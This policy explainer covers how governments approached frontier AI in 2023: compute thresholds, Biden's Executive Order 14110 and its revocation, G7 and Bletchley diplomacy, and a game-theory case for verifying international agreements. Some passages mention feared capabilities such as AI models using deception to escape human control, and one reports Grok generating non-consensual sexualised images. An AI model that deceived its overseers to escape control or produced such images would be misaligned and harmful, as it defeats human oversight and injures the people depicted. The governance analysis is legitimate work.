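# Complementing National AI Rules with International Agreements: Diplomacy and the Governance of Frontier AI in 2023

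## Frontier AI and the government response in 2023

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, such as those behind ChatGPT, which can write, translate, program and answer questions on almost any subject. Few governments had rules for such models before 2023. That year the United States, the European Union, Britain and China all wrote or drafted policies that covered them, and leaders said that national rules would need international agreements alongside them. By December the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, had published a voluntary code of conduct for developers, 28 countries and the EU had endorsed a non-binding declaration on AI safety, and the United Nations had set up an advisory body.

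### What counts as a frontier model

The usual definition of frontier AI comes from *Frontier AI*, a UK government discussion paper for the summit held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It covers highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". A frontier model of 2023 therefore no longer qualifies once newer ones overtake it. The definition also excludes narrow systems, however powerful, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

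In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) had earlier defined a frontier model as a foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that could have capabilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety. Including danger brings the definition closer to what regulators care about, but nobody can reliably tell before training which dangerous capabilities a model will have. They conceded that their definition was too imprecise for a regulation and suggested starting with models trained with some very large amount of computation.

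A developer trains a model by having it predict each next word in an enormous body of text, while a program repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce the error. This stage, called pre-training, takes most of the computation. The developer then fine-tunes the model on a smaller, selected dataset to make its behaviour more useful and acceptable. The model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in both stages.

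*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives a worked example. One Nvidia A100, a standard AI chip of the time, can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week at full speed. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, estimates that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train. That is roughly 110,000 chip-weeks, or 10,000 chips running for eleven weeks. Real chips run well below their rated speed, so the true figure is higher.

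A compute threshold is a rule that applies once training passes a set number of operations. The US executive order of October 2023 set its reporting threshold at 10^26 operations, and the EU's AI Act has a threshold at 10^25. On the same idealised 10,000 chips, a developer would reach the European threshold in about five weeks and the American one in about a year. The difference mattered at the time because Epoch AI's estimates for Inflection-2, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra run from 1 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^25, at or above the European threshold but below the American one. Epoch AI believes the first model to pass 10^26 was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025 (*How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?*, 2025).

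Compute appeals to regulators because it is easy to measure. A company can estimate it before training starts, and the firm that rents out the chips can confirm it without learning confidential details of the model. But it is a crude proxy for risk. According to the British paper's estimate, better algorithms roughly halved the computation needed for a given performance each year, so a fixed threshold gradually exempts more capable models. Work done after pre-training also weakens the threshold. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such work can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, while fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% to the computation. A model trained with 10^25 operations might therefore perform like one trained with 10^26 while staying well below the American threshold. Heim and Koessler conclude that regulators should use a threshold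 to choose which models to examine, and tests of the models themselves to decide what developers must do.

### Why so few companies built them

This is mostly because of cost. The British paper put the cost of developing a leading model at tens of millions of pounds, and forecast hundreds of millions or even billions soon. Universities could not afford that. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), counts "notable" models, a looser category than frontier models. For 2023 it attributes 51 to industry, 15 to academia and 21 to collaborations between the two. The United States had 61, China 15 and France 8. The field was even narrower at the very top, where American companies (Inflection, OpenAI and Google) developed all three of the models mentioned above.

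Regulators in Washington had only a handful of frontier AI companies to deal with, while regulators in Nairobi or Brasília had none at home and depended on what the United States chose to require. Development has since become less concentrated in one country but more concentrated in industry. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 50 notable American models in 2025 against 30 Chinese ones, with industry producing over 90% of the total.

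### What worried governments

Anderljung and colleagues listed the abilities they feared most: helping a non-expert make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks of unprecedented severity, producing disinformation tailored to each reader, and using deception to escape human control. Their evidence was uneven. They cited researchers who had set a drug-discovery system to look for poisons and got more than 40,000 candidate molecules, including known chemical weapons, but that was a narrow system of the kind their own definition excludes. They acknowledged that AI might help defenders against cyberattacks more than attackers, since both want to find the same flaws. They thought it was unclear whether models would develop a tendency to deceive, but rash to dismiss the possibility.

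They also wrote that the models in use in mid-2023 did not yet seem to have abilities this dangerous. The argument for acting anyway was that new abilities can appear without warning, developers struggle to stop people misusing a model once it is public, and copies can spread quickly. British officials accepted the general argument in their paper but noted that some experts thought some of the risks were overstated.

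Discrimination by AI systems was already happening, and national law can reach the employers and courts that use biased systems. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New Actions to Promote Responsible AI Innovation* (2023) describes a February 2023 order telling federal agencies to root out bias in their own use of AI, and a joint promise by four enforcement bodies to apply their existing powers. Diplomats spent more of their time on weapons, cyberattacks and leaked models because these cross borders much more easily.

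### How the matter reached heads of government

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by January more than 100 million people were using it, according to Murray (2023). GPT-4 followed on 14 March 2023. In *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4*, Guzman (2023) reported that the company claimed top-level scores on a range of standardised tests, including the bar exam.

Eight days later, the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the first of two open letters. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. Neither the pause nor the moratorium happened. The letter also called for new regulators, audits, and official tracking of very capable systems and large pools of computing power. The US executive order seven months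 later included similar tracking, whether or not the letter influenced it.

Twelve Members of the European Parliament gave the quickest political response to the letter. In *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament* (2023), they rejected its "more alarmist statements" but agreed that politicians had to pay attention. They promised rules for foundation models within the AI Act, which until then had focused on particular high-risk uses. They also asked Joe Biden and Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, to convene a global summit.

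In May 2023, the heads of AI companies began meeting government leaders. Vice President Kamala Harris met the chief executives of Alphabet, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI on 4 May. On 24 May, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Their joint statement, the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), lists "existential threats" among the risks they discussed. On 30 May, the same three chief executives signed a one-sentence statement, quoted in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compares that risk to pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, also signed it, as did professors at Chinese universities, but Meta's leaders did not.

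The one-sentence statement committed nobody to a policy, but it was easy to repeat. Von der Leyen recalled it in her annual address to the European Parliament that September (ANSA, 2023). In the same speech, she called for "minimum global standards" and a global panel on AI modelled on the one that assesses climate science (von der Leyen, 2023).

### Promises, orders, laws and treaties

Governments had several kinds of instrument to choose from, and they differ mainly in whom they bind.

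| Instrument | Who has to follow it | Legal consequence of a breach | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments | Companies that sign, as a promise only | None | Promises by seven US companies, July 2023 |
| Executive order | US federal agencies, and companies where an existing law lets an agency give them orders | Depends on the existing law | Biden's order of 30 October 2023 |
| Statute | Everyone within its scope | Usually fines or other penalties | The EU's AI Act |
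| Non-binding instrument (declaration, code, principles) | States or companies that endorse it, politically | None | The G7 code; the Bletchley Declaration |
| Treaty | States that ratify it | Responsibility under international law | None on AI in 2023; the Council of Europe was negotiating one |

An executive order has limited reach. In *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, Harris and Jaikaran (2024) count more than 100 actions that Biden's order assigns to over 50 federal bodies. To make AI companies report on their training, the government had to rely on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives presidents powers over industry. A later president can revoke the order.

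Treaties bind states, not the companies that train models, so each government still needs a domestic law or regulator to make its companies comply. Without one, neither a treaty nor a declaration has much effect on that country's developers. Declarations are weaker than treaties, but governments can agree on one in weeks, without asking their parliaments, and can copy its wording into law later.

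The four main jurisdictions took different approaches to regulating AI. The United States had no general AI statute and relied on company promises and the existing powers of its agencies. The executive order added reporting duties for the largest models. Britain proposed in March to leave AI to its existing regulators, guided by common principles, without a new law. The European Union was finishing a single statute for its whole market, with stricter duties for riskier uses. China regulated one technology at a time, with binding rules that made providers of public generative AI services responsible for the content their systems produced.

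### Small clubs and universal bodies

International forums differ in their membership. The G7 consists of the United States, Canada, Japan, Britain, France, Germany and Italy, with the EU taking part. The OECD, an economic organisation of 38 mostly rich countries, and the Council of Europe, a 46-country human rights organisation separate from the EU, are larger but still selective. Members of these groups tend to agree quickly because they want similar things. The United Nations is universal, and its 193 member states include rivals and countries with no AI industry, which makes agreement slower and the wording vaguer.

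Because the industry was so concentrated, a small group of countries could cover much of it. In Stanford HAI's count for 2023, G7 members account for 82 of the 109 notable models from the ten leading countries, with some joint work counted more than once. China has the largest share of the rest. The Bletchley meeting was an attempt at a middle course, in which the host chose the guests and included China. The UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023) also lists Brazil, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda among the guests.

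### Timeline, February to December 2023

- **16 February:** Biden orders federal agencies to guard against bias in their use of AI.
- **22 March:** The Future of Life Institute publishes the letter asking for a six-month pause.
- **17 April:** Twelve members of the European Parliament call for a global AI summit.
- **19–21 May:** G7 leaders, meeting in Japan, launch the Hiroshima Process on advanced AI.
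- **30 May:** The Center for AI Safety publishes the statement on extinction risk.
- **18 July:** The UN Security Council holds its first meeting on AI.
- **21 July:** Seven US companies make voluntary commitments on safety at the White House.
- **15 August:** China's interim rules on generative AI services take effect.
- **26 October:** The UN Secretary-General announces an advisory body on AI.
- **30 October:** Biden signs the executive order, and the G7 publishes its code of conduct.
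- **1–2 November:** Britain hosts the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.
- **15 November:** Biden and Xi Jinping, meeting in California, agree to hold government talks on AI.
- **8 December:** EU negotiators reach a political deal on the AI Act.

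## What the US executive order did at home and left to diplomacy

Executive Order 14110, which Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023, was the closest the United States came that year to a binding rule on frontier AI. Most of its 39 pages in the official edition concern other matters, such as privacy, federal hiring and discrimination. In section 4.2, Biden told the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies training the largest models, and in section 11 he told the State Department and several other agencies to promote American approaches to AI abroad. A president can require the reports without anyone's consent if an existing law allows it, but the success of the work abroad depends on what other governments are willing to do.

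### Which models and computers it covered

President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (White House, 2023) uses the legal term "dual-use foundation model" for a frontier model. It defines this as a model that is trained on broad data, generally without human labelling, has at least tens of billions of parameters and works across a wide range of contexts. The model must also perform very well, or be easy to modify so that it does, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Examples include making it much easier for non-experts to build weapons of mass destruction, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and using deception to escape human control. A model still counts if it has safeguards against these uses, which makes sense because people regularly find ways around safeguards.

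Like Anderljung and colleagues' definition, this one is hard to apply to a model that does not exist yet. Biden therefore added numerical thresholds, which were to apply until the Commerce Department wrote technical conditions of its own:

- **Models:** more than 10^26 operations in training, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences, such as DNA.
- **Computing clusters:** a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, on machines in a single data centre with links faster than 100 gigabits per second.

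Biden gave no reason for setting the biological threshold a thousand times lower. The likely reason is that models of DNA and proteins are far smaller than chatbots but could more directly help someone design a pathogen.

### What companies had to report

A company that was developing a covered model, or intended to, had to tell the government about:

- any training under way or planned, and how the company protected it from sophisticated attackers
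- who owned and held the model's weights (the parameters that training produces, which anyone can copy and run), and how they guarded them
- how the model performed in red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, and what the company did about the results.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, had 270 days to write guidance for the tests. Until then, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, software flaws, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication. The interim wording did not require companies to run these tests.

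Owners of large clusters had less to report: that the cluster existed, where it was and how much computing power it had.

The reporting duty rested on a provision of the Defense Production Act that lets the president demand information from companies to study whether American industry can support national defence. In a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained that makers of aircraft, surveillance equipment and cybersecurity software were building AI into their products, so the government needed to know who was developing the most capable models, how reliable those models were and how easily an enemy could steal or sabotage them. BIS also wanted to know about dangerous capabilities so that the defence industry could prepare for adversaries who used them. It justified all of this on defence grounds, even where the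 concern was plainly public safety. The order required companies to report information because the provision does not give the government power to license products.

### The thresholds in numbers

At full theoretical speed, a cluster that performs 10^20 operations per second would reach the model threshold of 10^26 operations in 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days. At 40% use, which is more realistic for a large training run, it would take 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. The cluster threshold therefore covered machines that could train a reportable model in roughly a month.

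Such a cluster would need about 320,000 A100 chips. The table compares it with the 10,000 chips used in the earlier example.

| Training run | Cluster at the limit, full speed | Cluster at the limit, 40% use | 10,000 A100 chips, 40% use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 operations (biological threshold) | 17 minutes | 42 minutes | 22 hours |
| 2.1 × 10^25 operations (GPT-4, estimated) | 2.4 days | 6 days | 6.4 months |
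| 10^26 operations (general threshold) | 11.6 days | 29 days | 2.5 years |

The cluster threshold was so high that a developer with a third of that capacity could reach 10^26 operations in about 90 days and would have to report the model but not the cluster. The biological threshold was low by comparison. A hundred A100s could reach it in about three months at 40% use, so it was within reach of a well-funded university laboratory. Most of the organisations that might have had to report a biological model were probably not among the handful of companies people associated with frontier AI.

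### "Prove" and report

Biden described much stronger requirements at the signing ceremony. According to the White House's *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order* (2023), he said he would use the Defense Production Act to make companies prove "that their most powerful systems are safe" before anyone could use them, and that companies would have to share "rigorous independent test results".

The order required companies to report test results, but section 4.2 set no pass mark or waiting period before a model's release and gave no official the power to block a release. The tests did not have to be independent. If a company's tests showed that its model could help a novice make a pathogen, the company would have met its obligation by reporting that result, and could then have released the model.

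The White House's *President Biden Issues Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a fact sheet for the press, is more accurate. It describes a duty to notify the government and share results, but it also goes too far in promising that these measures "will ensure" that systems are safe before companies make them public. If officials learn from a report that a model is dangerous, they can try persuasion or look for another law that applies. Whether that makes the model safe depends on what they find and how the company responds.

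The reporting requirement still went further than the voluntary promises of July, which a firm could drop without telling anyone. Under the order, the government would at least know which very large training runs were coming.

### A survey and an unfinished rule

The Commerce Department had 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to start collecting reports. Its Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey on 26 January to companies it had identified as developing or planning covered models.

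A survey covers only one moment, so BIS proposed a permanent reporting system on 11 September 2024. Any covered company would email the bureau each quarter if it had carried out a training run above 10^26 operations, acquired a large cluster, or planned to do either within six months. BIS would reply with detailed questions. The company would have 30 days to answer them, 14 days to correct an incomplete answer, and seven days to respond to requests for clarification. A company that reported once and then had nothing new to report would have to confirm this for seven more quarters before it could stop.

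BIS also raised the network speed for a reportable cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, dropped the condition that all the machines be in one data centre, and moved biological models to a separate survey. It specified that multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations. This is the basic step in training a model, so a company that counted it as one operation could have trained a model nearly twice as large before reporting it.

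The reporting burden would have been small. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that all the new respondents together would spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports, or about 330 hours each if there were 15. BIS also noted that the 10^26 threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use", so at first the reports would mostly have covered companies' plans.

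Public comments closed on 11 October 2024, less than a month before the presidential election, and BIS did not finish the rule before Biden left office. The order was in force for more than a year, during which the government carried out one mandatory survey and proposed a rule.

### How far the order reached abroad

The proposed rule applied to "covered U.S. persons", meaning American citizens and permanent residents, organisations formed under American law (including their foreign branches), and anyone located in the United States. An American company would still be subject to the duty if it trained its model at a branch in Ireland, but the wording seems to leave out a subsidiary incorporated under another country's law.

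Biden tried to get information about foreign developers through American cloud companies. Many developers rent computing power instead of buying chips, and some of the largest suppliers are American. Section 4.2 told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American suppliers to report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to pass on the same information and check their customers' identities, addresses, means of payment and IP addresses.

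For foreign customers, Biden relied on a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president restrict dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency. The emergency he used was one Barack Obama had declared in 2015 over cyberattacks. The interim test was also narrower than the one for American developers. A foreign customer's model counted only if it took more than 10^26 operations and the customer trained it on a cluster at the 10^20 limit. A customer who passed 10^26 operations by training for three months on a smaller cluster would not have met the test.

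The Commerce Department proposed the cloud rule in January 2024. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, a law firm's guide for clients, explains that a supplier would have to report when it knew of such a training run or was aware of a high probability of one. Deliberately not asking would be no defence. But this rule stalled too, and AGORA's database of AI policies still listed it as proposed and not enacted in March 2025 (*AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024)).

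Even a finished rule would not have covered a foreign company that trained a model on its own chips or on those of a foreign supplier, such as a laboratory in Beijing or Paris with its own data centre. No American supplier would have had the company as a customer to report, and the company itself had no duty to report to the US government. Export controls could make it harder for some of these companies to buy advanced chips, but could not make them disclose their test results. To get those results, the United States needed other governments to impose similar duties on their own developers, or needed the developers to disclose them voluntarily.

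### What Biden asked his diplomats to do

In section 2(h), Biden set out a general policy of working with allies on a framework for managing AI's risks and promoting safety principles "with other nations, including our competitors". He did not name the competitors, but China was the only one with an AI industry close to America's. The section contains no tasks or deadlines.

Vice President Kamala Harris was more explicit at the signing, saying the administration intended its domestic actions to "serve as a model for international action". She was leaving the next day for the Bletchley Park summit, where she planned to work with allies to apply existing international rules and, where necessary, build support for new ones. She also argued that the United States could build a global consensus as no other country could, because American companies led the industry.

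The White House fact sheet names four efforts that the order would "support and complement":

- the G7's Hiroshima Process
- the British summit
- the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments that supports AI research and practical projects and was about to meet under India's chairmanship
- the discussions at the United Nations.

It also lists 20 countries and the European Union that had discussed AI governance with the administration over the previous months. They include Brazil, India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates, so the consultations went beyond rich allies. China is not on the list, so the consultations did not yet match the promise to engage with competitors.

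The actual instructions are in section 11. The dates below come from counting the order's deadlines in days from 30 October 2023.

| Task | Who led | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Explain US AI policy to allies and expand cooperation with them | State Department | None |
| Establish a strong international framework for AI's risks and benefits | State Department | None |
| Write a plan for global engagement on AI standards | Commerce Department | 26 July 2024, then a progress report within 180 days of the plan |
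| Publish a playbook on AI in global development | State Department and USAID, the foreign aid agency | 29 October 2024 |
| Write a global AI research agenda | State Department and USAID | 29 October 2024 |
| Plan how to encourage other countries to adopt AI safety guidelines for critical infrastructure, such as power grids | Department of Homeland Security | 26 July 2024, then a progress report within 180 days of the plan |

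Every deadline was for a document that American officials could write on their own. The international framework, which mattered most, had no deadline, presumably because no president can set one for other governments. Biden also did not tell anyone to negotiate a treaty.

The order did specify two things the framework should include. The State Department was to encourage allies to support voluntary commitments like those American companies had made, which 15 firms had signed by then, and to develop "common regulatory and other accountability principles" for foreign nations. That phrase is broad enough to cover reporting duties like those in section 4.2, but nobody had the specific job of getting other countries to copy those duties. The United States mainly set out to export the voluntary part of its policy.

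Biden limited the first task and the work on standards to matters "outside of military and intelligence areas". A separate national security memorandum was to cover those areas, including ways to counter adversaries' military use of AI. It is slightly odd that the reporting duty at home was based on a defence law and on arguments about the defence industry, while the diplomats who were supposed to extend American policy were limited to civilian matters.

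### What the agencies produced in 2024

The White House reported in *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024), published on the order's first anniversary, that agencies had completed every action due in the first year, more than a hundred in all. The three published products of section 11 appeared on time, with NIST's standards plan in July 2024 and the development playbook and research agenda in September.

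Technical standards are agreed specifications, in this case for describing an AI system, handling its data, testing it and managing its risks, among other things. They matter to diplomacy because companies in different countries can follow the same standard even where laws differ, and regulators can refer to it in their own rules. Biden wanted the plan to follow NIST's existing AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. If other countries adopted standards based on it, American companies would find foreign requirements familiar.

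The playbook was to apply the same framework to conditions outside the United States, such as different economies, institutions and human rights situations. The research agenda was to set priorities for studying AI in those settings and cover AI's effects on labour markets. Both were aimed largely at countries that used AI without building frontier models, and neither would have given the US government information about a foreign developer's training runs.

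These documents could have had influence without binding anyone, as standards and advice often do. But that influence takes years to develop, and the order was revoked within months. NIST published its plan on 26 July 2024, and a progress report was due by 22 January 2025, but the order requiring that report was no longer in force by then.

### Revocation and replacement

Donald Trump revoked Biden's Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and just under 15 months after Biden issued it. The revocation is in section 2(ggg) of Order 14148, according to a note to the US Code reproduced by CustomsMobile.

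Revoking an executive order does not automatically undo everything agencies have done under it. Trump dealt with that three days later in the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025). He told his advisers to review every action taken under Biden's order and identify any that stood in the way of a new policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Agencies were then to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, granting whatever exemptions the law allowed until they could do so. Trump also asked for an action plan within 180 days. His order has no equivalent of section 11 of Biden's order and no instructions about working with other governments.

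In September 2025, Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) reproduced BIS's spring agenda, which still listed the reporting rule at the "final rule stage". The entry may simply have been left over, and there is no sign that BIS ever issued a final version. BIS did not strictly need Biden's order to issue one, because its authority to survey industry came from the Defense Production Act and a 2012 delegation, both of which remained in force after the order was revoked. But the Trump administration had no wish to use that authority for this purpose.

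Trump returned to foreign policy on AI in July 2025, when the action plan he had asked for called for exporting American AI technology to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance" (quoted by the law firm Miller Chevalier). The White House's *Executive Order 14320* (2025) set up a programme to do this. Groups of companies would propose complete packages of chips and data centres, data systems, models, security measures and applications for particular countries or regions. The government would back the chosen packages with loans, guarantees, investment and political risk insurance.

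The State Department again had a leading role. Biden had directed it to seek common principles for managing AI's risks, whereas Trump directed it to write a strategy for exporting American AI technologies and standards, coordinate US participation in multilateral initiatives on deployment, and help partner countries create "pro innovation" regulatory environments. It was also to analyse foreign regulations that might put American products at a disadvantage, which could include safety rules that Biden's diplomats might have welcomed as a step towards common principles.

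Both presidents wanted other countries to adopt American standards, and Trump's order refers to American "governance models" as well as technology. But Biden's officials hoped that shared standards would help governments manage the risks of AI, while Trump's hoped that they would help American companies sell it.

### Was an executive order too weak a base?

One objection to Biden's approach is that he asked other governments to build on an executive order that his successor could revoke with a signature. Laws in Europe or Asia take years to write, and a government that matched its reporting rules to the American ones, so that companies could file the same information in both places, would have lost that benefit when Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Foreign officials could see this risk in 2023, with an election a year away, and it gave them a reason to discount what Harris told them.

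In the order's defense, Biden had no stronger instrument available, because Congress had passed no law on frontier AI. He acknowledged at the signing that "we still need Congress to act", and he was due to meet a bipartisan group of senators the next day to press the case. If he had waited for Congress, Harris would have gone to Bletchley Park with only the companies' voluntary promises. The order also took effect at once, put dozens of agencies to work, and showed that the country with most of the leading developers was prepared to make them disclose some information.

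I think this reply is right about the decision to sign, but it does not answer the objection about durability.

Some of the weakness was also avoidable. BIS took more than ten months to propose its reporting rule. A final rule is harder to remove than an order, because an agency normally has to publish a proposal to repeal it and consider comments. Trump's instruction to grant exemptions in the meantime was meant for such rules. A final rule would probably have kept the reporting requirement in place for months longer, not years, since a determined administration can eventually repeal one. Only a statute would have required Congress to repeal it.

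The objection is weaker for anything that other governments or companies adopted as their own. Trump could cancel instructions to American agencies, but he could not revoke a code that the other G7 members had endorsed. From that point of view, Biden's weak domestic base was a reason to put more effort into diplomacy while he was in office.

### US policy on frontier models in late 2026

Trump later moved partway back towards government testing. In June 2026 he signed an order asking AI companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). The review is voluntary. National security agencies can get early access to the models most capable of cyberattacks but have no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary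 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

The administration finalised the testing framework in August but had not published it in September (CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The delay makes the framework less useful to diplomats, because other countries cannot align their tests with a framework they have not seen.

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton (2026), *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). Trump and six AI companies also reached a separate, more substantive voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino (2026), *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, all American, took part in the White House meeting, and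 officials were considering whether to give the commitments legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Vice President JD Vance nevertheless used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles (2026), *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

Federal policy on frontier models therefore depends mainly on the companies' cooperation, as it did in the summer of 2023. The 2026 arrangement goes further than Biden's order by letting officials examine a model before its release instead of reading the developer's account of its tests, but it is weaker in that a company can decline. Neither president gave the government the power to keep an unsafe model off the market, though Biden's word "prove" implied it, and neither arrangement requires a foreign developer with its own computers to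 disclose anything.

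## Why international agreements were wanted and how compliance could be checked

The executive order could not make a foreign developer with its own chips report anything, and any other country's law would have had the same limit. This was one reason people gave in 2023 for wanting international agreements alongside national rules. But under an agreement, a government that restrains its own companies wants to know that its rivals are doing the same. Checking this is called verification, and since 2023 researchers have done a good deal of work on whether it is possible for AI.

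### Arguments for international rules

A country can regulate its own developers well and still be harmed by a model trained elsewhere. Someone who steals a model's weights can copy them to any country within hours, and a pathogen or malicious program that the model helped to create can spread just as widely. Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* describes a more recent case from December 2025, when xAI's chatbot Grok began producing thousands of sexualised images of people without their consent. This is a weaker example because each country can order a company that serves its residents to stop, while such an order would do little about weights that are already circulating.

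Developers can also leave a jurisdiction. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters in London that the company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, though he took this back within days. That would have meant withdrawing a product. Moving a laboratory is harder, because researchers would have to move home and large data centres take years to build, but a company can fairly easily rent chips abroad for a single training run.

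Governments worried most that if they slowed their own companies down with tests and delays, companies elsewhere might overtake them. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) think this fear has already weakened regulation. They point out that lawmakers in the United States and China seem to have backed away from stricter proposals, and that American lobbyists argued that strict safety rules would give up the country's lead to China.

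Finally, conflicting rules are expensive. If five governments each require a different safety test and a different report, a developer has to do similar work five times. A large company can hire people for this, but a small one may stay out of some markets.

These arguments call for different kinds of agreement. To reduce costs, governments only need to accept each other's tests and forms, and companies will usually help because they save money. The fear of falling behind is much harder to address, because each government has a reason to break the agreement after signing it.

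### A two-country example

Suppose two countries, North and South, each have one frontier developer. Each government chooses either strict rules, which require tests before release and slow the developer down, or lax ones. Each country starts with 4 points (all the numbers are invented), and then:

- strict rules cost the country that adopts them 1 point in delay and expense
- if only one country is lax, its developer pulls ahead, which gains that country 2 points and costs the other 2
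- each lax country creates a risk of accidents and misuse that costs both countries 2 points.

The table gives the totals, with North's first.

| | South is strict | South is lax |
|---|---|---|
| **North is strict** | 3, 3 | −1, 4 |
| **North is lax** | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

If South is strict, North gets 3 points with strict rules and 4 with lax ones. If South is lax, North gets −1 with strict rules and 0 with lax ones. North therefore does one point better with lax rules whatever South does, and the same is true of South. In this prisoner's dilemma, both choose lax rules and get 0 points, although strict rules in both countries would have given them 3 each.

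Suppose the two governments now promise each other to be strict, but neither can see what the other does. North still gains a point by breaking the promise and knows that South would too, so both countries will probably be lax despite the agreement.

Inspections can make compliance the better choice even if they miss some violations, provided the penalty is large enough. If inspectors catch a violation with probability p, and the violator then loses F points, perhaps because other countries stop selling it chips, a country that breaks the agreement gains 1 point but loses p × F points on average. Each country therefore does better by complying whenever p × F is greater than 1. With a penalty of 4 points, inspectors need to catch just over a quarter of violations. With a penalty of 1.25 points, they need to catch more than 80%.

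A country also gains less from cheating the sooner it is detected. Suppose the only penalty is that the other country also goes back to lax rules. Over ten years, a country that complies earns 3 points a year, or 30 in total. A country that cheats earns 4 points a year until the other side finds out, and nothing after that. If detection takes one year, the cheating country ends up with 4 points. It would have to go undetected for eight years to earn more than it would by complying.

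This depends on how much a lead is worth. If it were worth 10 points instead of 2, breaking the agreement would gain 9 points, and the expected penalty would have to be greater than 9 to deter it. Someone who believes that the first country to build a superhuman system will dominate all the others should therefore doubt almost any agreement, or insist on nearly perfect checks. If a lead were worth less than 1 point, each country would do better with strict rules even if the other was lax, and neither would need an agreement to adopt them. This may be true for a government that expects a careless developer to harm mainly its own citizens.

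*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) uses the same comparison and argues that without verification, states may be unable to make deals that all of them want.

### The case for relying on national law

In 2023 most frontier developers were American, so Congress could have regulated most of the industry without other countries' agreement. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the London think tank Chatham House, say the United States has no incentive to accept international limits because it can regulate at home if it chooses. In June 2026, US power over AI developers also affected users abroad. Two of the most capable American models went offline worldwide for 18 days because of the US government, according to Rasser (2026) in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and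 Shutting AI Down*, and other countries' governments had no vote.

American rules could slow even developers they do not cover. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that Chinese companies learn from American models, by training on their outputs or stealing their algorithms, so slower progress in the United States would slow progress in China. They propose starting with domestic regulation and then trying to extend it internationally.

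This was a strong argument in 2023, but it is weaker now that Chinese companies produce more than half as many notable models as American ones. Relying on American law also leaves every other country dependent on the current president's policy, as the revocation of Biden's order shows.

A second argument for national law is that one large market's rules can spread without a treaty. The legal scholar Anu Bradford called this the "Brussels effect". A company that wants to sell in the EU has to meet European standards, and if making two versions of a product costs more than making one, it will meet them everywhere. Other governments may then copy the rules, since their companies already follow them.

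AI fits this pattern only partly. Developers train a large model once, at great expense, so a European rule about training would affect the model that everyone uses. But a company can easily switch off a feature for European users or launch it there later. Wilkinson and colleagues judge that the effect "has yet to materialize in AI", partly because Europe has few frontier companies and other governments care more about attracting investment. They also report that most major AI companies have agreed to follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which suggests the rules have influenced companies more than governments.

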